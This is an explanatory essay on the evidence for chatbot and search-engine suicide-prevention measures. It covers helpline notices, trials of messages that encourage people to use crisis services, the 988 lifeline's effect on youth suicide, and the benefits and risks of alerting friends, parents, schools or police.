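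Clinicians' ratings substitute for that evidence. They draw on guidelines for human helpers, such as asking directly about suicide and addressing what keeps a person from seeking help. It is reasonable to expect the same behavior to help from a chatbot, but it might not. A person may be comforted when a friend asks a direct question, because the friend obviously cares about the answer, but feel nothing when software asks it. A reply can also meet every criterion in a scoring guide and have no effect.

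A large company would have enough users to run a proper trial. If 1% of the people who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts attempted suicide in the following month, and a better way of replying halved that, a trial would need about 4,700 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI's weekly estimate of 1.2 million people is more than a hundred times the total needed for both groups.

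Following up with participants would be harder. They would have to agree to be contacted, and those who agreed might be less isolated than those who refused. Some would stop answering, and the researchers couldn't tell whether they had lost interest or died. The company would also produce evidence that one version of its product left more people in danger, and its lawyers might not want that while families are suing.

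Researchers can't ethically give one group replies they expect to be harmful, but they could compare two replies that clinicians consider equally good, such as one that offers a helpline immediately and one that first asks what happened that day. The researchers could ask participants a day and a month later whether they had spoken to anyone and whether their suicidal thoughts had eased. Those outcomes are much more common than suicide attempts, so a trial of a few hundred people might be enough to detect a fairly large difference.

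## Whether people use the helplines they are shown

A helpline notice can help someone only if it appears, the person reads it and contacts the helpline, someone there answers, and the conversation does some good. Search engines have shown such notices since 2010, much longer than chatbots have, so a lot of the evidence comes from search.

Google added its notice after an employee pointed out how easily people could find harmful information about suicide. That November, the company reported that calls to the US lifeline had risen by 9% since the notice appeared. As Scherr, Arendt and Haim note in *Algorithms without frontiers?*, Google didn't say what period this covered. The figure also had no comparison group, so calls may have been rising anyway. If the notice did cause the increase, a notice on one website brought a national helpline about one extra call for every 11 it already received.

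### Whether the notice appears at all

In *Abyss or Shelter?*, Haim, Arendt and Scherr used 1,200 virtual agents, programs that imitate people using a search engine, to search Google in Germany for suicide-related terms. The helpline notice appeared after 25% of searches that suggested someone might be in danger, but after only 11% of searches for help, such as "overcoming suicidal thoughts". Scherr, Haim and Arendt (2019) ran similar tests in 11 countries for *Equal access to online information?* and found that how often the notice appeared depended heavily on the language of the search.

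In March and April 2021, the same researchers ran 1.6 million searches in 17 countries and 16 languages. The notice had become much more common since 2017, and in Germany it appeared after 76% of searches for help. But it never appeared in Sweden, one of the first 14 countries where Google had offered it. The table shows how much the results could differ between languages within one country.

| Language and country | Notice after searches suggesting danger | Notice after searches for help |
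|---|---|---|
| English, United States | 100% | 68% |
| Spanish, United States | 94% | 25% |
| English, Canada | 100% | 69% |
| French, Canada | 99% | 62% |
| English, India | 100% | 68% |
| Hindi, India | 13% | 0% |
| Telugu, India | 0% | 0% |

These percentages can change within weeks. In Britain, the notice appeared after about 68% of searches for help in early March but only 38% a few weeks later.

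The notice was less common after searches for help in every language where it appeared. It should be more common after these searches, because people already looking for help are probably the most willing to use a helpline. A chatbot could repeat the mistake if its classifier responds only to messages that sound dangerous. A woman who calmly asks how people get over suicidal thoughts should see a helpline at least as readily as one who writes that she wants to die.

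### What people searched for next

People may also overlook a notice that does appear. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) cites eye-tracking research in which people tended to ignore anything that looked like a banner. But *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?* (Cheng and Yom-Tov, 2019) cites a study in which the suicide notice's prominent position did attract attention.

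Cheng and Yom-Tov studied what people did after being shown a helpline. Yom-Tov worked for Microsoft, which owns Bing, and they had ten months of anonymous Bing searches from the United States, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Taiwan. They also had search records from people who had installed a browser toolbar and agreed to share their data, so they could compare Bing with Google.

Of the people who clicked Bing's notice, 38.6% later made another suicide-related search, compared with 40.1% of those who didn't. If clicking made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large 42% of the time (P = 0.42). The analysis covered about 50,000 people, but its test statistics imply that only about 750, or 1.5%, clicked the notice. With so few, the true difference could be anything from a fall of five percentage points to a rise of two. People who clicked the notice were somewhat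 less likely to click other links on the page (83.7% against 91.5%).

People who click a notice may differ from those who don't, so this comparison is hard to interpret. Comparing Google with Bing partly avoids the problem, because in Hong Kong and Taiwan only Google showed a notice. In Taiwan, 75.5% of Google users searched for suicide again, compared with 80.1% of Bing users. In Hong Kong, the figures were 75.0% for Google and 69.6% for Bing. Neither difference was statistically significant.

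Only the share of prevention pages among the ordinary search results predicted later searches for suicide prevention. The rate of such searches was roughly 18% higher when all the results were prevention pages than when none were (a hazard ratio of 1.18). Cheng and Yom-Tov recommend ranking those pages higher, but a larger share of them also went with a very slightly higher rate of later searches for suicide methods (a hazard ratio of 1.01). Some people may have kept searching because the pages hadn't given them what they needed.

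A search log can't show whether anyone called a helpline, since people can read the number on a laptop and dial it on a phone. The log also looks the same whether someone stopped searching because she felt better or because she had hurt herself. Other searchers may be students writing essays, whom a notice couldn't help. Cheng and Yom-Tov concluded that the notices were not associated with harm and that any improvement in what people search for is small. That is a fair reading of the data, but it doesn't establish whether the notices lead to calls.

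### An advertisement that led to calls

Onie and colleagues came closer to counting calls. For 16 days in 2019, they ran a Google ad in the United States, shown to people who searched for suicide-related terms. It linked to a simple page with the national hotline. The ad appeared 16,505 times and received 664 clicks, which led to 101 calls. That is one call for every 163 times the ad appeared, and each call cost $13.57.

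Google's own notice probably appeared at the top of many of the same pages, so some callers may have skipped it and used the ad below. But there was no comparison group, and some callers might have found the number anyway. The researchers also didn't record whether anyone answered the calls or how the callers were afterwards.

In March 2022, a randomized trial sent Australians who clicked on a suicide-prevention ad to either a general website or one designed for their age group. The sites offered personal stories, calming activities and links to support services. The researchers counted a visit as a success if the person opened the list of services, downloaded something, clicked to call a service or stayed for more than two minutes. About 25% of visits to the general site met this standard, compared with 21% of visits to the tailored ones. The trial therefore provides no evidence that tailoring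 by age helps, and it can't show whether the ads prevented any suicides.

In the Australian data, people who searched for help clicked 6.3% of the time, and people whose searches suggested general distress, such as loneliness or debt, clicked 5.1% of the time. People who searched for phrases that openly expressed suicidal thoughts clicked only 3.5% of the time. A company that judges its notice by the average click rate could therefore overestimate how well it reaches the people in most danger.

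### Asking people why they won't call

People who avoid helplines often have reasons, and a short exchange might address them. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock tested this in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (2019), using Koko, which then ran an anonymous peer-support service inside messaging apps. Morris co-founded Koko.

Koko's classifiers and moderators identified 1,580 users who seemed to be in crisis, and all of them saw a list of crisis services. Koko also asked about half of them how likely they were to use one, and only 21.8% answered "very likely". Those who gave any other answer then saw a menu of common reasons for not getting in touch, each with a few sentences in reply. Users most often chose "I just want to chat" (53%), followed by not wanting the police called (43%) and having thoughts that felt too intense (31%).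 Anyone who chose the reason about the police could read that helplines send emergency responders in less than 1% of cases.

Koko typically followed up about 11 hours after showing the list. Among those who replied, 48.9% of the people who had received the extra messages reported using a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the others. However, only 41% of participants replied. If we assume that nobody else used a service, the figures fall to 20.5% and 16.1%. One more person would use a service for every 11 people shown the messages by the first calculation, or for every 23 by the second. People at high risk were slightly less likely to reply, although that may have been due to chance.

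Some of the replies may also have been inaccurate. Among people who told Koko it had flagged them by mistake, 40.7% later reported using a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some of them had been in crisis and denied it. Some may instead have reported using a service when they hadn't.

The trial also suggests that people prefer texting a helpline to calling one. In the group with the extra messages, 18.5% reported using Crisis Text Line and only 5.2% the suicide hotline. The messages hardly changed hotline use, which was 4.6% in the other group.

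Morris also worked with Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) on *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources*, a randomized test of a single-session exercise on social media. They note that many platforms automatically show hotlines to people who search for or post words such as "suicide", but that little research has examined whether young people use them. The Koko result therefore deserves an independent repeat, with the helpline itself counting the contacts.

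### A tool people opened without calling anyone

In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (2024), Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, including Jaroszewski, adapted Koko's messages for people they could follow more closely. They recruited 74 American adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week and sent them six short surveys a day for two weeks. When someone rated their intent to kill themselves above 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, ResourceBot asked whether they were having a hard time, offered crisis services and responded to their reasons for not using them. It appeared at most once a day.

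ResourceBot appeared 221 times to 36 people, who opened it and responded 87% of the time. When the researchers asked an hour later whether they had used a crisis service, none of the 165 answers was yes.

The sample is too small to show that the true rate of use is zero. If about 35 people responded independently, as many as 10% of similar people might use a service. The result is still much worse than Koko's. The most common reasons people gave for not using a service were that they didn't think it would help (46% of answers) and that they had handled things on their own (42%). A fifth mentioned the time and effort.

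Some of this doubt came from experience. Before the study, 25 participants had called a crisis line, and they rated its helpfulness at 1.1 out of 5 on average. Those who had texted one gave it an average of 1.2. The study could not include people who had recovered, and they may remember their calls as more useful than people still having suicidal thoughts do. Still, a message saying that helplines help is unlikely to persuade someone who has tried one and found it unhelpful.

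Repetition may also have made ResourceBot less effective. Coppersmith and colleagues used the same messages each time, and most people saw them more than once, whereas the Koko trial tested a single exposure. This supports the worry that someone who has dismissed hundreds of chatbot banners will also dismiss one that appears when they need help.

The study also shows how misleading it could be for a company to count clicks as attempts to get crisis support. The study's app had a permanent list of crisis services, and participants opened the details of individual services 199 times. In the daily surveys, only one person reported calling a crisis line.

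### Offering something other than a phone number

Google's *Crisis Jam Connect with people you trust* (2023), a presentation with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, similarly acknowledges that people who see Google's helpline notice may not be ready to call. In May 2023, Google therefore added four ready-written messages that a person could copy and send to someone they knew. The association helped write them with advice from people who had been suicidal. These advisers recommended less text and plain language. They also pointed out that some people have nobody to write to, so the messages also had to work when sent to a helpline.

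The advisers had doubts about the word "trust" and suggested referring to people who care instead. Someone may hesitate to call their sister a "trusted contact", the term OpenAI uses, even if she would drive over at once. When Google gave the presentation, it was still collecting data on whether the messages helped.

In the US, people in crisis turn to family or friends more often than to the 988 helpline, which is a good reason to help them contact friends. *Mental health crises and help seeking among US adults in 2024*, a national survey, found that 73% of adults who had been through a mental health crisis in the past year had sought help. Of those who sought help, 53% had turned to health care providers and 40% to family or friends, but only 17.5% had contacted 988. About one in eight of all the adults in crisis had therefore used the helpline.

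Tumblr offered short courses alongside helplines. People who searched the site for any of more than 1,300 mental health terms saw links to crisis lines and received a direct message from Koko's chatbot. The chatbot could direct them to peer support, a crisis line or one of three courses, each lasting five to eight minutes. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* (Dobias, Morris and Schleider, 2022) studied the courses over 12 months.

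One course encouraged people to plan an activity that mattered to them, and 25% of those who started it finished. Completion rates were higher for a course on reinterpreting stressful situations (57%) and one for teenagers who self-harm (56%). Those who finished the self-harm course reported less self-hatred afterwards (5.1 on a seven-point scale, down from 5.7) and a somewhat stronger wish to stop self-harming. People who finished the other two courses felt less hopeless.

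These results cover only people who finished a course, and those who found it useless probably left before rating it. The study also had no control group or later follow-up. The longer versions, which take about half an hour, have stronger evidence. In a randomized trial with 2,452 adolescents, the full version of the activity course reduced depressive symptoms three months later. But Dobias and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone on Tumblr contacted a crisis line, so their study can't show whether a course leads people to a helpline or replaces one.

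### Whether contacting a helpline helps

Most people who use a helpline seem to feel better by the end. The 2026 review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals with suicid-related thoughts* includes nine studies of telephone crisis lines in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Taiwan and Lebanon. All nine found less suicidal distress after the call, though they measured it in very different ways.

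People tend to call when they feel worst, so many would have felt somewhat better an hour later even without calling. A trial that randomly refused to answer some callers would show whether the call itself helped, but it would be unethical. Scherr and colleagues cite some evidence that the improvement lasts, from field studies in which suicidal thoughts and hopelessness fell during the call and kept falling over the following weeks. They also write that crisis services stopped 79.6% of clients from killing themselves. That overstates the result, because the figure comes from callers' own perceptions, and callers can't know what they would have done without the service.

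The evidence on deaths has improved recently. The US lifeline, which had used a ten-digit number since 2005, switched to 988 in July 2022. Calls more than doubled, according to Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*. Vishal Patel of Harvard Medical School and his colleagues used earlier death records to forecast how many people aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide by the end of 2024 without the change. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports 35,529 actual deaths, which is 4,372 (11%) fewer than the forecast of 39,901.

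A forecast can be wrong for reasons unrelated to a helpline, so Patel's team ran several checks. The gap remained when they left out the pandemic years. Shastri (2026), in *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch*, reports that the reduction was smaller among people over 65, who use the line less, and that England, which launched nothing comparable, saw no similar change.

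The researchers also compared the ten states where answered calls rose most with the ten where they rose least. Deaths were 18.2% below the forecast in the first group, where calls rose by 146%, and 10.6% below in the second. This is consistent with the helpline saving lives, but deaths were well below the forecast even where calls grew least. If other causes explain the whole gap in those low-growth states, only the remaining 7.6 percentage points in the high-growth states could be due to 988. That estimate is probably too low, since calls rose in the low-growth states too, though Michiko Ueda-Ballmer of Syracuse University told Scientific American that states that promoted 988 may also have been investing in other kinds of prevention, which could make it too high.

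The 988 program therefore probably saved lives, though the number is uncertain. An earlier review, *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*, found only "some evidence" that crisis lines prevent suicide, and Patel's study strengthens the case. But the study evaluated a national service with new funding, publicity and links to local crisis teams, so it doesn't show that displaying the service's number in a chatbot would have a similar effect.

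A person who decides to call also needs someone to answer. According to US government figures, the average wait fell from more than two minutes to about 40 seconds during 988's first year. That is a national average, so waits may still be long on a busy night or in a particular state. *Utilization and Operational Performance of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline*, a 2026 study of Nevada, notes that data on individual states are still limited. Most states have no permanent funding for their call centers. The proposed federal budget for 2027 is $534.6 million for an expected 11 million contacts, or about $49 for each. If chatbots send many more people to 988 on the same budget, it will have to spend less on each contact or waits will get longer.

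### What carries over to chatbots

A helpline notice by itself is probably less effective in a chatbot than in a search engine. More than half of the reluctant Koko users just wanted to chat, and a chatbot already lets them do that. For someone searching the web, a helpline may be the first offer of conversation, but a ChatGPT user would have to leave one conversation to start another with a stranger. In a recent Ueda-Ballmer survey of adults under 50, far more people named generative AI than 988 as a possible source of support.

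This also gives chatbots an advantage over search engines. A chatbot can ask whether the user is likely to call, find out why not and respond to that worry. The Koko messages tried to do this with a fixed menu. If the user says she hates talking on the phone, the chatbot can suggest a text service. In the ResourceBot study, people chose services they could text over ones they could call by 81 to 19. The Koko trial gives this approach modest support, but the ResourceBot result is a reason not to expect too much. Neither study used a modern chatbot that could respond to what a person had just written.

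Companies could find out fairly quickly which notices lead to contact. A chatbot maker could show two versions at random, each with its own number or link agreed with a helpline. The helpline could then count answered contacts from each version without learning anything about the conversations. If 0.6% of people called after seeing the ordinary version, as with the ad that Onie and colleagues ran, and a better version raised this to 0.9%, about 13,000 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Based on OpenAI's 2025 estimate, ChatGPT could fill both groups in less than a day. The test would measure contact rather than survival, but it would be much better than counting clicks.

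Even a low rate of calls can justify a notice. If 0.6% of the people at risk who see a notice call the helpline, nine in ten callers get through, and one in ten of those is much better off as a result, the notice would make a large difference to about one in 1,850 people at risk. The 0.6% comes from an ad shown to all kinds of searchers, and the other two figures are invented. If only 12% of a company's flags were correct, it would show roughly 14,000 unneeded notices for each person it helped this much. At one second to dismiss each, those notices would take up about four hours of other people's time, which is very little if notices sometimes save a life. But more than 99% of the people at risk would see the notice and not call, and the chatbot's usefulness to them would depend almost entirely on what it wrote next.

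## What happens after someone else is alerted

An alert can bring help to someone who would never call a helpline, but only if the person who receives it does something useful. No published study appears to have tracked what happens after a chatbot alert. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many alerts it has sent to parents and trusted contacts, how many of those users were in danger, or what the recipients did. Meta counts its referrals to emergency services but doesn't publish what responders found.

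OpenAI's first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, from October 2026, could have filled part of this gap. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) gives the report's main finding in its title. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI also found that nearly half of the teenagers who got a reminder to take a break paused or ended the chat within five minutes. Press accounts of the report mention no figures on alerts. A parent's response to an alert is harder to measure because it happens outside the app, but OpenAI could survey each recipient a week later, asking whether they reached the user, whether the alert was right and whether anyone called the police. It could ask the user the same questions, since a parent and child might answer differently.

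Outside testers can only check whether alerts arrive. In the test reported in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), 450 prompts led to two alerts, although psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of the prompts called for crisis resources. One alert concerned suicide and self-harm, and the other concerned disordered eating. Neither alert was repeated as the sensitive conversations continued. A mother who talked to her son after a single alert might therefore take the lack of further alerts as a sign that he was better.

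OpenAI told the outlet that it has committed to alerting parents within an hour once the accounts are linked. Linking can take hours because the company checks the parent's identity to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong adult. That justifies some delay, but even a prompt alert to the right parent is only the first step in helping the teenager.

The nearest evidence on what follows comes from older systems that alerted friends, schools or the police.

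### Facebook's calls to first responders

From 2011, Facebook users could report a friend's worrying post, and the friend would get an email encouraging them to contact the US suicide lifeline. In 2017, after some people had broadcast suicides live on the site, Facebook began using software to find such posts and videos without waiting for a report.

Harmless posts vastly outnumber suicidal ones, which made it hard to train a classifier to tell them apart. Facebook (2018) explains that its engineers made progress with a smaller set of harmless posts, which users had reported as possibly suicidal but trained reviewers had judged not to show anyone at risk. Many were exaggerations about things like homework, so the classifier learned from cases that had confused people. It also used replies, and CBS News' *Facebook Screens Posts For Suicide Risk, And Health Experts Have Concerns* notes that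 a comment such as "Are you OK?" could count as a sign of danger.

Facebook's reviewers read the flagged posts in the same way as posts that users had reported. If someone seemed to need immediate help, the company could ask the local police or other responders to visit. By late 2018 Facebook had extended the flagging system to many countries, but not to Europe, which had just introduced stricter privacy law.

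Facebook reported contacting local authorities in 3,500 cases, according to New Atlas' *Facebook's suicide prevention algorithm raises ethical concerns*, and Meta counted 19,000 referrals for 2025. These figures show that such calls became routine, but not how many of the people were in danger, how many went to a hospital, or how they were doing a month later.

Much of the criticism from the biostatistician Ian Barnett and the psychiatrist John Torous concerned this lack of openness. In *Ethics, transparency, and public health at the intersection of innovation* (2019), they praised Facebook's ambition but argued that the program should meet the standards of clinical research, including outside review and informed consent. Torous thought the average user might not even know about the screening. He told The New York Times that it was "black box medicine", because nobody outside Facebook could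 tell what the company was detecting or whether its response suited the risk (quoted in Advisory Board, 2019).

Facebook replied that speed is crucial, that its software doesn't measure anyone's overall suicide risk, and that looking for suicidal posts is not the same as collecting health data. This reply partly answers the privacy complaint but doesn't address whether the visits help.

Five Facebook employees had defended the program the year before in *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence* (Gomes de Andrade, Pawson and colleagues, 2018). They started from the same point about social connection that OpenAI later used to justify Trusted Contact, and added that Facebook is in a unique position to help because people's friends are already on the site. They also described the competing values behind the company's design decisions. Their argument is a good reason for Facebook to try to help, but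 it applies better to prompting a friend to write than to sending a police officer, who is usually a stranger.

The program also had outside supporters. John Draper, who ran the national lifeline, said Facebook had long been ahead of other companies, although his organization had advised Facebook and taken its money. *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don't Let the Perfect be the Enemy of the Good*, by the legal scholar James Toomey, called the demand to regulate the software like a medical product "misguided and alarmist". Toomey may be right that a full approval process would have delayed a useful service. But Facebook could have published results without one, and after nine years the program no longer needs the leniency given to an experiment.

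A count of referrals, such as Facebook's, is hard to interpret because it gives equal weight to cases as different as two that The New York Times described in December 2018. In Rock Hill, South Carolina, a man was livestreaming a suicide attempt, and people who called the police couldn't say where he was. Facebook helped officers find him, and he survived, very probably because they reached him. In Ohio, an officer visited a woman because of a post. She denied any suicidal thoughts, but he told her that she could go to a hospital voluntarily or he would take her there. He may have prevented her death, or he may have made her leave home when she was in no danger.

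The legal scholar Mason Marks warned about cases like the second. His piece in The Regulatory Review, *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* (2019), lists warrantless searches of people's homes, violent encounters with the police and worsening mental illness among the risks. His law review article, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention* (2019), adds unnecessary confinement and a higher risk of suicide. Marks concluded that Facebook should do less monitoring. He identified ways the program could hurt people but couldn't measure how often it did, for the same reason that its defenders couldn't count the lives it saved.

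### Why Samaritans Radar lasted nine days

Samaritans, the British helpline charity, tried alerting ordinary people instead. At the end of October 2014 it launched Samaritans Radar, an app for Twitter. Once a user signed up, the app scanned the posts of everyone they followed for phrases that might suggest distress. If it found one, it emailed the user the post with advice on how to respond.

The people whose posts the app scanned hadn't agreed to this and weren't told about it. Samaritans pointed out that the posts were already public. But someone who tells a few hundred followers about a bad night doesn't expect software to pick out that post and send it to her former boyfriend. The app couldn't distinguish a friend from a harasser, and a harasser could easily have used it to learn when she was most vulnerable. Mental Health Today's *Facebook 'robot' moderators deployed on suicide watch*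 recalls that many people felt under surveillance. People who discussed suicidal thoughts on Twitter also feared that strangers would interrupt with uninformed advice.

An opt-out couldn't have solved this, because people would have needed to hear about the app and then give their names to a suicide charity in order to be left alone. Samaritans suspended the app on November 7.

The app let the people receiving alerts choose whose distress to hear about, when that choice should have belonged to the person in distress. ChatGPT users choose their own trusted contact, so the app's failure is weak evidence against alerting a friend the user has chosen. It is a strong warning against a system that would pick a friend from someone's contacts or past conversations. The app closed too soon for anyone to learn whether any of its emails led to a helpful reply.

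### Software that watches students

American schools have much longer experience with such alerts. Companies such as Gaggle scan what students write in their school accounts, and Gaggle's staff review what the software flags before they contact the school. In an emergency they phone a school official, and if nobody answers they may ask the police to do a wellness check.

In August 2025 the Associated Press published records from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, involving violence and other subjects as well as suicide. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, and over 200 of the false alarms came from homework. Staff thought the remaining incidents, around 400, were worth attention, and some of the students involved may have had no other way of telling an adult.

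The same investigation reported that the school district in Polk County, Florida, received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. They led to 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations under a state law, or about one for every seven alerts. The software did a great deal of good if all 72 children were in immediate danger, but if the officers were mostly being cautious, dozens of children had a frightening experience for little benefit. It is unclear from these totals which is closer to the truth, because nobody reported how the children were afterwards.

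An alert can also reveal more than suicide risk. In March 2025, the Seattle Times and the Associated Press reported that they had been able to open almost 3,500 unredacted student documents after asking the school district in Vancouver, Washington, for records about its monitoring. At least six students had potentially been outed to school officials because the flagged writing mentioned that they were gay or transgender or were struggling with their gender. A student may write about being gay because it is the reason for his distress, so a reviewer can't easily report the distress without revealing that he is gay. OpenAI avoids part of this problem by leaving the transcript out of its alerts.

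Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, looked for evidence that such software prevents suicide (Ayer, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk*). School staff told them in interviews about at-risk students whom the staff wouldn't otherwise have identified. But the researchers found no comprehensive study of the software's effect on suicide, and little evidence about its harms. Boudreaux later told reporters that more alerts won't prevent suicides in a school that has too few counselors.

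A chatbot company that alerted schools would face the same limit. A good counselor can see a student the next morning and again the following week, which is more than most police officers can offer. But a school without a good counselor may have only a principal and an officer to send.

### When a helpline sends responders

Helplines have to decide whether to call emergency services for people who may not want them. The 988 Lifeline says that under 2% of its calls involve emergency services, including cases where the caller agrees. The government expects 11 million contacts in 2027. At a rate of 2%, that would mean about 220,000 dispatches, although texts and chats may lead to fewer than calls do.

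The decision is much more common when someone is in immediate danger. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Who Are at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) examined counselors' reports on 491 such callers. In about three-quarters of the calls, the counselor got the caller to help keep themselves safe, and in about a quarter, the counselor sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation.

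Even with the callers in the most danger, a trained person can usually find an alternative to sending emergency services by talking to them. An OpenAI reviewer who only reads the conversation can't do that. If the company began referring suicidal users to the police, its reviewers might send officers to many people whom a helpline counselor could have helped over the phone. It would be better for the chatbot to offer a live counselor first, and let the counselor decide whether to call emergency services.

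A wellness check can also be dangerous. The Washington Post counted 178 people whom American police shot and killed between 2019 and 2021 after they, or someone on their behalf, had called for help. Police make a very large number of such visits, so the chance of death on any one of them is small. Milder harms are probably much more common. Officers may take someone away in handcuffs in front of the neighbors, or the person may get a hospital bill they can't pay. In 2018, after the former soldier Chelsea Manning's posts about suicide alarmed people online, officers entered her apartment with guns drawn while she was out.

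Some cities send mental health workers instead of the police, which should reduce these risks. But a company calling from another state can't always choose who responds.

### What a hospital stay does in borderline cases

Officers may take the person to a hospital, where a doctor can decide to hold them against their will. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) studied the effects of these involuntary holds in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. If a doctor there judges that a person is a danger to themselves or others, the hospital can hold them for up to five days, and a court can extend the stay.

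To study hospitalization, Emanuel and colleagues used differences in how readily doctors hospitalize patients. Comparing hospitalized patients with released ones would be misleading, because doctors try to keep those who are most ill. In the emergency department, the next free doctor usually takes the most urgent case, so whether a patient gets a strict or a lenient doctor is largely luck. Doctors near the lenient end hospitalized 64% of the people they evaluated, and those near the strict end hospitalized 93%.

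Suppose that one doctor of each kind sees 1,000 similar patients. The strict doctor hospitalizes 290 more of them. If three more of the strict doctor's patients then die, and the doctors differ in no other way that matters, the extra hospital stays must account for the extra deaths:

effect of hospitalization = difference in death rates / difference in hospitalization rates = 0.003 / 0.29 ≈ 0.01.

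The estimated rise of one percentage point applies only to patients whom one doctor would keep and the other would send home, because both doctors would have made the same decision about the rest.

The analysis covered 16,630 first evaluations by 424 doctors at 14 hospitals. It compared patients who arrived at the same hospital at similar times, and measured each doctor's tendency to hospitalize from their other cases, so that the decision about a patient couldn't influence the measure. For about 43% of the patients, the decision was a judgment call, meaning some doctors would have hospitalized them and others wouldn't.

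For these patients, hospitalization raised the risk of dying by suicide or overdose within three months from 1.1% to 2.1%, and the risk of a violent crime charge from 3.3% to 5.9%. An ordinary comparison of hospitalized and released patients found no significant difference in either outcome. The results could differ because hospital care protects the patients who clearly need it and harms some of the others.

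Lost work and housing may explain part of the harm. In the quarter after the evaluation, hospitalization reduced earnings by $1,128, or about 19%, though people who stayed five days or less had no significant loss. It also raised the use of homeless shelters by 1.5 percentage points in the following month among people who hadn't used one in the past year. Patients weren't significantly more likely to use outpatient care or keep taking their medication, two of the main ways a short stay might have helped.

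The method assumes that patients get their doctors at random, and that doctors affect patients only through the decision to hospitalize. The writer Freddie deBoer doubts both assumptions in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky, as Well as Irresponsible*. His first doubt is weaker, because Emanuel and colleagues found that characteristics such as age, sex and education didn't predict which kind of doctor a patient got, although the doctors' patients might still have differed in their unrecorded problems. The second is harder to dismiss. A different team treats patients on the psychiatric ward, but a lenient doctor might also be better at calming and advising people before sending them home. Emanuel and colleagues would then mistake the effect of lacking good advice for an effect of the hospital stay.

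The study also covers only adults under 65 in one county, where doctors hospitalized 78% of the people they evaluated. In a place that hospitalized a much smaller share, the borderline patients would be more seriously ill and might benefit. The study combines suicide with overdose, so it can't isolate the effect on suicide. Emanuel and colleagues warn in their *Frequently Asked Questions* against concluding that all involuntary hospitalizations do more harm than good.

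The study also does not measure the effect of an alert or a police visit, because everyone in the main comparison had already reached the emergency department. Emanuel and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of the evaluation itself by using differences in how often officials approved requests for one. Some approved 73% of requests and others 95%. The estimates suggested harm but were too imprecise to show whether there was any.

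The study still matters for chatbot companies because a user's message will often leave a doctor with a judgment call. A user may write something alarming, then deny it when the police arrive. If the doctor is strict, the alert could leave her worse off, even though everyone involved was trying to protect her.

### What friends and relatives can do

Even if a chatbot alerts a friend, the police may still get involved. In Allegheny County, friends and relatives made nearly half of the requests that led to evaluations, and police generally took the person to the hospital. Emanuel and colleagues heard many accounts of people cutting ties, or trying to, with whoever had reported them. If a trusted contact panics and calls the police, the user could also lose that friendship.

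The most encouraging evidence comes from a program that prepared friends and relatives first. In the Youth-Nominated Support Team trial, 448 teenagers who had been in a psychiatric hospital for suicidal thoughts or attempts received usual care, either alone or with support from adults they had named. Staff explained the teenager's treatment to these adults and phoned them every week for three months. King, Arango and colleagues (2019) checked death records 11 to 14 years later and found that 13 of the teenagers in the usual-care group had died from any cause, compared with 2 in the group with nominated adults.

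That difference is striking, but it is based on 15 deaths in a trial that wasn't designed to measure them. The effects on suicidal thoughts had been much weaker. The adults also had far more help than a trusted contact gets. They knew about the teenager's difficulties from the start and could discuss them with a professional every week, whereas OpenAI's contact receives a short message and a page of advice. The trial supports letting people choose who will help them, but it provides much less evidence about whether one unexpected alert would help.

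Light contact can sometimes help. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention*, Motto and Bostrom (2001) sent short, friendly letters to people who had left a psychiatric hospital and didn't continue treatment. Those who got the letters had a lower suicide rate over the first two years than similar people who didn't. Later studies of such messages have had mixed results, and the letters came from hospital staff, not friends. But the staff asked for nothing in return, which may be a good model for what a friend should write after an alert.

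OpenAI could borrow from both programs fairly cheaply. When a user's brother agrees to be a trusted contact, it could offer him a short practice conversation and the number of a helpline that advises relatives. If he gets an alert and is unsure whether to call the police, a counselor could help him decide, and he'd be less likely to call only because he was frightened. A week after the alert, OpenAI could remind him to get in touch with the user again.

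### Choosing between a friend, a parent, a school and the police

Alerts are easiest to justify when they go to a friend the user has chosen. The user has agreed to the loss of privacy, and the friend can often find out within minutes whether the alert was right. If it was wrong, the likely result is an awkward phone call. There's no proof that these alerts save lives, but the benefits don't have to be very large to outweigh an awkward call.

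A parent can do more to help a teenager than a friend can, such as staying home with her, making the house safer and arranging treatment, but can also do more harm. An alert is reasonable when a teenager has written something specific and serious, but reviewers should first check whether the conversation mentions violence or fear at home. If it does, the company should look for a safe adult or a child-protection service instead of sending the parent the standard message.

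A school is a poor default recipient for alerts from a student's private chatbot account. Its staff may include a skilled counselor, but they can also discipline the student, keep a record and call the police. Alerting the school is easier to justify when it provides the chatbot, as long as students know who will read the alerts and somebody qualified is available to respond. Without that person, the school will mostly pass the alert on to someone else.

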